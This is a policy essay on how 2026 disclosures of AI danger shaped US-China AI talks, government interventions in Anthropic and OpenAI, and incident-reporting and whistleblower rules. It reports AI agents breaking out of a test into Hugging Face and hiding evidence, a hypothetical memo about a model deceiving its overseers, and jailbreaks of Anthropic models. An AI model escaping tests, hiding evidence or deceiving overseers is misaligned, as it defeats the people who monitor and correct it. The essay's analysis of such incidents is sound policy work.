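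Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC described a more direct threat. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies run much of the same open-source software as American ones. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, would hear about flaws first and repair their systems, while Chinese companies would have to find the flaws themselves and stay exposed for longer. IDC exaggerated somewhat, because anyone can install a repair to open-source software once its maintainers publish it. But Anthropic restricted Mythos to keep it from attackers, and IDC's argument shows how such a precaution can look from abroad like arming one side. By July the programme covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

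Li Yan, of the state-backed think tank CICIR, went further in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), describing the restricted release as "an exclusive AI club" meant to preserve American leadership. In Li's view, the release made independent Chinese technology a matter of national security. Three weeks earlier, an essay from the same institute had cited Mythos as evidence that China and the United States needed to manage AI risks together. Neither article was a government statement, and the difference between them suggests that Chinese experts had not settled on one interpretation.

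Estimates of the American lead also varied. An imaginary sales pitch in Founder Park put hostile countries six months to a year behind, while IDC thought the gap in some kinds of security research could widen. American officials publicly claimed a lead. Before the May summit in Beijing, Trump said he would remind Xi Jinping that the United States was ahead, according to Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the United States "the undisputed leader", Semafor reported.

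### What officials said and did

The most alarming account of the Chinese government's views comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relayed Bloomberg's report that officials feared Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon and resented being denied even ordinary access. In case Washington acted first, they were also drafting possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies. Sanctions would have cost Anthropic little, since it does not operate in China, and none of these plans would have sped up the development of a Chinese model.

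Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model* summarised a New York Times report that a representative of a Chinese think tank had pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos at a private meeting in Singapore. The company refused. The request alarmed the National Security Council, and American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved it. A government might want access so that it could repair its banks' software, copy the model or attack with it. The Americans were in the condition Jervis described, unable to tell which purpose was behind the request.

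In public, Chinese officials talked mostly about safety. In June, a vice minister of the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, promised to strengthen prevention and explore cooperation on regulating AI, according to ChinaTalk. In July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. Reuters reported the same month that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits could keep hacking tools from criminals, but they could also preserve a Chinese advantage, so they don't reveal the government's motive.

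ChinaTalk's contributors saw no sign that regulators had closely examined Kimi K3 before its release that month, which suggests that official concern had not yet restrained Chinese companies.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. American technical experts wanted to discuss extreme risks, but China sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. There were no more formal talks on AI risk until 2026, when Trump and Xi discussed it at three meetings.

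| Meeting | What a government published | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China announced an AI dialogue between the governments | Bessent said talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Bessent had made the channel a focus of the preparatory talks |
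| Shenzhen, November | China's account called for AI to stay under human control | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Bessent of human involvement in military decisions |

The firmest agreement between the U.S. and China came in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both governments' texts, which match closely, though the White House wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI", and the White House promised another exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither text committed anyone to slower development.

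The channel could still be valuable. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have suspected the American government, and a prompt call could have prevented retaliation. Such calls would make a crisis less likely without slowing either country's developers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought regular working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

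The Shenzhen meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders added little in writing. On 19 November, Trump opposed global AI regulation there, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how it would work.

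### Did disclosures cause the talks?

The Mythos announcement probably helped restart talks between the U.S. and China. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials said shared alarm over the model had prompted quiet discussions before the May summit. The article also quoted someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the Biden-era dialogue and found little interest. He said that had changed "in the past few weeks". MacCarthy and Schonander also call the announcement the turning point.

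Mythos seems to have changed minds in Washington more than in Beijing. Zhao Hai, a scholar at a Chinese state academy, called for new government talks in January, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. Both spoke before anyone outside Anthropic and its circle had heard of Mythos. Singer adds that Chinese researchers had begun their own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's Jack Clark thought the results were similar to his company's.

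Bessent gave a different explanation, saying that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This theory suits the country in the lead, but it could be partly true, since a government that can't match a weapon has good reason to seek limits on it. The theory also gives Washington a reason to keep racing while it negotiates. The Daily Signal's *Hegseth* reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted both guardrails and a continued American advantage. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expected Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and wanted tighter export controls alongside any talks. A Chinese official could easily see that combination as confirming Li's argument about containment.

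The leaders had agreed to a dialogue in May, and officials had considered an emergency channel before that, so the summer's disclosures came too late to start the talks. In July Quartz (2026) described plans, which followed from the May summit, for a meeting before Xi's visit on 24 September. The Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation may still have given AI a larger place in the September talks. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the leaders' agenda to fears of catastrophe.

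Both governments first suspected that the September warnings were a trick to slow them down. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. They still agreed on the incident channel before the end of the month, which they could do because a hotline puts neither of them behind in the race. Their suspicion would have been a much greater obstacle to a proposal to slow development.

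### A reaction or an older plan?

Chinese calls for self-reliance after April are poor evidence that Mythos accelerated anything. The Communist Party had already called for greater technological independence and wider use of AI in its proposals for the next five-year plan, published in October 2025, and Li's article fits that policy.

A changed schedule, like the Navy's decision to bring Polaris forward, would be better evidence. If a Chinese ministry moved a planned AI system for finding software flaws from 2028 to 2027 soon after 7 April, Mythos would be a likely cause. A decision to move scarce chips from commercial developers to a hacking project would also be better evidence. Budget comparisons would help too. If spending on robotics rose as fast as spending on AI for hacking, the increase probably came from a general plan, because the Mythos announcement contained nothing about robots.

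Officials might cite Mythos to justify spending they already wanted. The American officers who cited the Gaither Report had wanted more missiles before it was written, and a Chinese ministry that has long wanted a bigger budget would have a similar reason to cite Mythos. A document that cites Mythos would be more convincing if it came from officials who had opposed the spending before April and then changed their minds.

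## National-security framing and government control of developers

A disclosure can also change how a developer's own government treats it. National-security framing means treating a technology mainly as a matter of state survival and rivalry, and under it a warning can speed up development. Officials who hear that a system is dangerous may conclude that it is powerful, and therefore a national asset. They will then not want to slow down work on it or share it with foreigners, and they may take control of the company that built it and treat employees who object as security risks.

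The American government took nearly all of these steps with the atomic bomb. Between March and June 2026 it intervened four times in the business of leading AI companies but stopped well short of running them.

### Securitisation

In 1998 Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of "securitisation", the process by which an issue leaves ordinary politics and becomes a matter of security. Someone with enough standing declares that a danger threatens the survival of a "referent object", usually the nation, and justifies emergency measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, stresses that the declaration takes the issue out of ordinary politics only if its audience, such as legislators and the public, accepts it.

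The theory is compatible with the threat being real. In the 1950s, American politicians spoke about actual Soviet nuclear weapons in much the same way as they spoke about a missile gap that didn't exist.

Warnings of human extinction are also attempts at securitisation. Jacob Coxon wanted emergency restraint to protect humanity when he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the United States has to win instead treats speed as the emergency measure needed to protect the nation. A frightening disclosure can support either position, so its effect depends partly on which one officials adopt.

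*High vs. Low AGI* also suggests that people resist such claims about technology they know from work and more readily accept them about technology they have never used. An office worker who has watched a chatbot misread a spreadsheet may doubt that the technology threatens the nation, but almost nobody outside the government can check a classified test of hacking skill. According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), the theory explains how AI became a security issue better than it explains what governments then do about it, which depends on each country's institutions. The American government mostly used its existing powers over military purchasing and exports.

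### From danger to national asset

Officials are often right to conclude that a dangerous AI system is powerful, because a more capable system can do more damage. But a state can use a powerful system only if it can direct what the system does. Mythos is useful to an intelligence agency because it finds security flaws when asked. An agent that breaks out of a test and hides the evidence is just as capable, but a military could not rely on it.

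All four American interventions came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, so none was a response to that escape. Officials worried about what people could do with the models. On 30 June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

A government can also decide that it is better off without a powerful technology. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, although the weapons worked. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and biological weapons would have been most useful to poorer countries without them. AI hacking tools pose a similar problem for a country with so many computer networks to defend. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and secretly expanded its own programme. American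 officials now fear the same kind of betrayal from China. Giving up frontier AI would also mean giving up a very large industry, whereas biological weapons made little money.

Officials who want to protect an asset may have to choose between keeping it from foreigners and developing it quickly. An AI company will lose income and working time if it can't share its models with its foreign customers and researchers.

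### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. People who think they are in a race have less patience for deliberation about safety and start to see foreign colleagues as opponents. If a rival country hears the talk and speeds up, the race becomes real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished these dangers from those of an actual race, such as skipped precautions and war, and from the danger of one winner having too much power. They wanted researchers to describe AI as something countries could develop together for everyone's benefit.

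The missile gap took much the same course. But the advice is hard to follow if companies or countries are already racing. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement had to mention "intense competitive pressure" to explain why they needed the government's help, and so told everyone there was a race.

Politicians have used competition with China to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

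Voters seem harder to persuade. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes an experiment in which Americans read one of three short news articles or none. One quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking, warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China, perhaps on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

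The nationalist article changed little. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. But the researchers had told everyone, including people who read no article, that an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered without hearing about a race. The questions also covered military spending and cooperation, so the answers are only indirect evidence about support for domestic safety rules.

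Ordinary polls cover those rules but lack a randomly chosen comparison group. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that when Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority chose stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. The company found similar results a year earlier, although most voters also wanted to keep America's lead. America's New Majority Project concluded from an older poll that the threat of China taking the lead could soften support for restrictions, but 66% of respondents still favoured policies that limit rapid development.

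Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans in July 2026 thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reported that people more familiar with AI applications considered American leadership more important. The race argument may therefore gain support as more people use AI, unless the people who already know it well are simply more enthusiastic about technology.

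### "The Chinese won't pause"

Bessent has made the argument most often. In June 2026 he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, he said the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. He added that if China won, there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). President Trump has similarly warned people who want to slow AI or restrict data centres.

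The argument needs four premises:

1. China would keep going if the United States paused.
2. China would then overtake the United States.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that a pause would reduce.
4. The United States can't persuade China to pause as well.

Chinese companies are trying to catch up, but it is less clear that the Chinese government is trying to win a race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that it is, and Transformer reported evidence that the American narrative about such a race rests on misconceptions about China's priorities.

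The United States has misjudged a rival's progress before. It began work on the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. By the middle of 1942, German officials had concluded that they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, but American intelligence did not establish this until late 1944. The Manhattan Project continued even after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat is the only physicist known to have left the project because Germany posed no nuclear threat.

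Whether China would overtake the United States depends on how long the pause lasts. British tests in 2026 put the best Chinese open-weight model four to seven months behind the American frontier at hacking. A pause of a few weeks, like OpenAI's that summer, would use up little of that lead, but a year-long pause could eliminate it. If Chinese companies depend on distilling American models, they would also have less to copy during an American pause.

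Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence also give reasons not to race. A government has a strong reason to race only if it thinks superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But then its rival must expect to be at the winner's mercy, and might attack or sabotage the leader before it is too late. Racing also makes it more likely that the winner will lose control of its own AI, in which case it has not won anything.

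They also argue that the contest is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that, in addition to the earlier payoffs of 4 units for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone and 1 each if both race, each country gets 3 if both hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Now suppose that any race has a 50% chance of ending with nobody in control of the AI and no benefit for anyone. A country that races alone can then expect only 2 units, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing, because it can expect 0.5 units instead of 0.

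Bessent's conclusion follows in both games if he is certain that China will race. Talks are almost hopeless in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would gain by breaking any agreement. In a trust dilemma, the main obstacle is doubt about what the other side will do, so both sides would want to keep an agreement if they could check on each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* likewise argues that countries might accept a moratorium out of self-interest.

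This depends on governments believing they could lose control. A president who thinks the risk is a hoax will see a prisoner's dilemma, even if his advisers do not. Evidence of danger could therefore weaken the case for racing, but only if it convinced both governments. They would also need a way to detect secret training, and neither has agreed to inspections.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported in November that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Trump had agreed to an incident channel in September but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The agreement contained no request for either country to slow down, so it does not show whether China would refuse.

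### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The first of the four interventions began as a contract dispute. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

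On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its removal within 180 days. The label also stopped contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that she said invoking national security was "not a blank check". She also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

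The federal appeals court in Washington left the other designation in place. In April it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military purchasing during a war, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved dispute. Judge Karen Henderson replied that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the court to agree.

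This dispute came to a head three weeks before the Mythos leak, and no disclosure of danger caused it. Hegseth wanted fewer limits on how the military used Claude. The designation was therefore an attempt to direct an existing model towards the state's purposes, and it did not stop Anthropic from training its next model.

### The order of 2 June

Mythos seems to have made the administration less relaxed about new models. On 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, would use the test to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to these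 models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them, and to help the government select those partners.

The order said that none of this authorised mandatory licensing. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it might make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The withdrawal is the clearest case in the sequence where fear of falling behind delayed, and may have weakened, a security measure.

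### Eighteen days without Fable

The administration soon went further than its own voluntary scheme. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because that was the only way to comply immediately.

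The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reported a slightly different account from an official, who said another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The immediate trigger was therefore probably a private report rather than a public disclosure, although officials already knew from Anthropic's announcements what such models could do.

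Anthropic said the reported method was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it had also said at Fable's launch that no safeguard was perfect. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release anything. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process.

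The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. The government had gained continuing influence over Anthropic's releases without buying a share in the company or passing a law.

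The order was meant to protect an American asset, but it also gave foreigners a reason to build their own models and may have encouraged America's competitors. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to depend less on American AI, and Z.ai's share price jumped.

### GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Anthropic's model had thus become a standard for judging a competitor's, so the Mythos announcement probably contributed to this delay.

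OpenAI first gave 20 partners access to GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the model, and OpenAI kept experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited launch.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's release, but a White House official insisted that no permission was "required or granted". That was legally correct under the June order, but the government had just forced Anthropic, a competitor, to take its best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. However, OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the action against Anthropic.

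| Intervention in 2026 | Effect on development | Effect on release or use | What the government gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation, 3 March | None known | Pentagon told to remove Claude, and contractors barred from using it on defence work | Leverage over the terms of military use |
| Executive order, 2 June | None | Early government access for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Classified testing and a say in who gets early access |
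| Export order, 12 June | Foreign staff lost access to two models | Fable offline worldwide until 1 July | Promises about future models |
| GPT-5.6 request, reported 25 June | None known | Public release about two weeks later | Testing, and approval of the first customers |

Only the export order could have slowed research directly, because it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could still use all its other models, and it has not published an estimate of the lost work. The delays to Fable and GPT-5.6 restrained only releases, since engineers at both companies could keep training stronger systems while the government examined the finished ones.

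None of the four measures ordered a developer to work faster either. The government did not take over a laboratory the way it had taken over work on the atomic bomb. National-security framing had more effect on racing when officials used it in September to argue against a slowdown and Republican leaders in Congress repeated the argument.

### The Szilard petition

The atomic bomb project shows how a government can suppress dissent once it controls a technology. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had helped persuade the American government to study the bomb in 1939. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, distrusted Szilard so much that he drafted an order in 1942 to intern him as an enemy alien. The secretary of war refused to sign it.

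In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. They warned that using it could open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Robert Oppenheimer discouraged Edward Teller from circulating the petition at Los Alamos, where other scientists were designing the bomb.

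Szilard's group obeyed the secrecy rules and sent the petition through official channels. Groves held it until 1 August, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later. He might well have gone ahead even if he had read it. But the signatories could not appeal to Congress or the public, because hardly anyone outside the project knew the bomb existed. The Army kept the petition secret for more than ten years, although it contained no instructions for making a weapon.

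### "Born secret"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made this kind of secrecy permanent. Governments normally classify a document when an official decides that releasing it would do harm. Under the Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule can cover a private citizen who has never seen a government file.

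In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the Act's ban on disclosing such information violates freedom of speech.

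A similar law for AI would prevent competitors from legally using a leaked training recipe. But if the law made an entire document like the invented memo secret, it would also keep the warning from legislators and other developers.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

In October 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, a committee of scientists led by Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them three months later. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past links with communists.

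After a closed hearing in spring 1954, a three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result four to one, but based its decision on his character and associations. He had admitted lying to security officers during the war, so he was not punished for his advice alone. Still, any scientist with a clearance could see that opposing a weapon might be used against them in a security case. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

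### Has this happened in AI?

No individual AI researcher appears to have lost a clearance or been prosecuted for arguing that development should slow down. Szilard's colleagues could not legally have published anything like the employees' July statement or Coxon's accusations. The best-known attempt to silence AI staff came from a company, OpenAI, which until 2024 asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it or risk losing their shares. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

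The closest parallel involves Anthropic. ABC News quoted Judge Lin's finding that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. If she is right, they used a security label to punish a critic. The Washington court rejected the company's free-speech claim against a related designation, so the law is unsettled. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's warning that the ruling would expose other firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. However, the dispute was about military use, not a warning that AI was escaping control. Anthropic could also fight the government openly in court, and it raised $81 billion from investors while the case continued.

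Classified testing is the most likely route to a worse outcome. The June order lets the government share the NSA's results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require anyone to tell the public. An engineer who resigns from an AI company and describes an alarming result risks a lawsuit, while someone who learned of the same result through a classified test could go to prison for describing it.

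## Disclosing danger without revealing capability

Classifying a test result keeps it from rivals but also prevents the public from being warned. It would be better to release the warning and withhold any information that helps competitors go faster. The fictional memo about a deceptive model shows how hard it is to separate the warning from that information.

### Redacting the memo

The memo described the model's deception, the speed of its research and the method used to train it. The company would probably redact the training method first. Legislators would hardly miss it, but outside safety researchers would, because the training might explain the deception. For example, a model rewarded when its results seem to hold up may learn to make bad results look good.

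Suppose the company then removes the research speed from the memo. The memo now reports only that an unreleased model deceived the people overseeing it. Rivals can still infer that the model probably works alone for long stretches, because staff rely on a model's account of its work only if they aren't checking every step. If the memo adds that staff caught the deception by comparing three weeks of the model's reports with computer logs, rivals also learn roughly how long those stretches are.

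Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the company has automated much of its research. It guesses a company that had done so would produce such a memo half the time, and any other company a tenth of the time. After reading the redacted memo, the rival should raise its estimate to (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 68%, even though the memo no longer contains any figures about research.

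Redactions can also reveal information, as the missing papers on fission did to Georgy Flerov. If a company redacts its research speed only when the figure is impressive, rivals will assume that any redacted figure is impressive. A company could avoid this by always redacting the figure, even when progress has been slow.

The company could cut the memo down to the statement that an AI model misled some employees. Rivals would learn almost nothing from that, but outsiders would also learn too little to show otherwise if the company called the problem a minor bug.

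Some dangers are much easier than others to disclose without revealing a model's capabilities. If an agent escaped from a test because an engineer had left a password in a shared folder, the news would mostly reveal the engineer's carelessness. Deception and hacking are harder to disclose this way because the model's skill is a large part of the danger.

### Who sees the evidence

A company could show the full memo to a few people instead of cutting it down for everyone, and there are four designs for doing this.

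| Design | Who sees the evidence, and when | What everyone else learns |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential incident report | A regulator, usually within days | A summary, perhaps months later |
| Evaluators inside the company | The evaluators, while development continues | Their conclusions, after the company has asked for redactions |
| Protected whistleblowing | An official, when an employee decides to report | Nothing, unless the official acts or publishes |
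| Notice to rival developers | The developer, and an auditor if there is one | Rivals learn at once that a model has failed a test, but the public may not |

### Incident reports

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. They can black out trade secrets and details that would threaten security in the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

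New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours for reporting, but *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the act does not take effect until the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines for these reports, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

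A confidential report can lead to restraint only if the recipient can act on it. The Commission can restrict a model's sale. California's emergency office can pass a report to legislators or the federal government, but it can't order a company to stop training.

Under California's SB 53, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the Hugging Face break-in to the state. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in met the law's definition of a reportable incident, since it began in a test. If OpenAI had reported it only to the state, the public would have received an anonymised summary in 2027, and employees of other AI companies would have had nothing to react to in July unless Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in itself.

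In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) argued that companies should also have to preserve the logs of such incidents. Without them, a regulator has to trust the company's description of what its agents did.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. It might protect the safety staff who wrote the invented memo but not an engineer on the training team who noticed the same deception. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their reports.

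European law gives more protection to people who go to the press. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. An employee can go public after reporting to an authority if the authority fails to act in time, usually within three months. They can go public immediately if the danger is imminent. However, the directive protects reports of illegal conduct, and a company can build a dangerous model without breaking the Act.

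The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the main federal proposal in the United States, would close that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who tell a manager, a regulator or Congress about a substantial danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law, and employers could not make them waive that right. Congress had apparently not passed it by early December 2026. Anthropic's employees have still gained some federal protection, because the company's stock-market listing brought them under a law that protects staff who report shareholder fraud. That law would help an employee who thought Anthropic had misled investors about a dangerous model, but not one who thought the company had described the danger honestly and carried on.

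None of these American rules protects an employee who gives the memo to a newspaper. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed that companies let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not retaliate against people who went public if those channels failed. They accepted that they should still protect trade secrets. Under those terms, a whistleblower could disclose the deception but not the training recipe, although rivals could still draw the inferences described above.

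### Evaluators inside the company

A regulator usually hears about a danger after the company decides there is something to report. Evaluators working inside the company might notice it first. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

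Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, the company would show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their conclusions. When METR assessed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. It gave up that right under the arrangement it announced in October, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

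METR's assessment of 5 November shows how evaluators can reveal doubts that a company's public report omits. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might be higher. The public learned of this doubt only because METR had read both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

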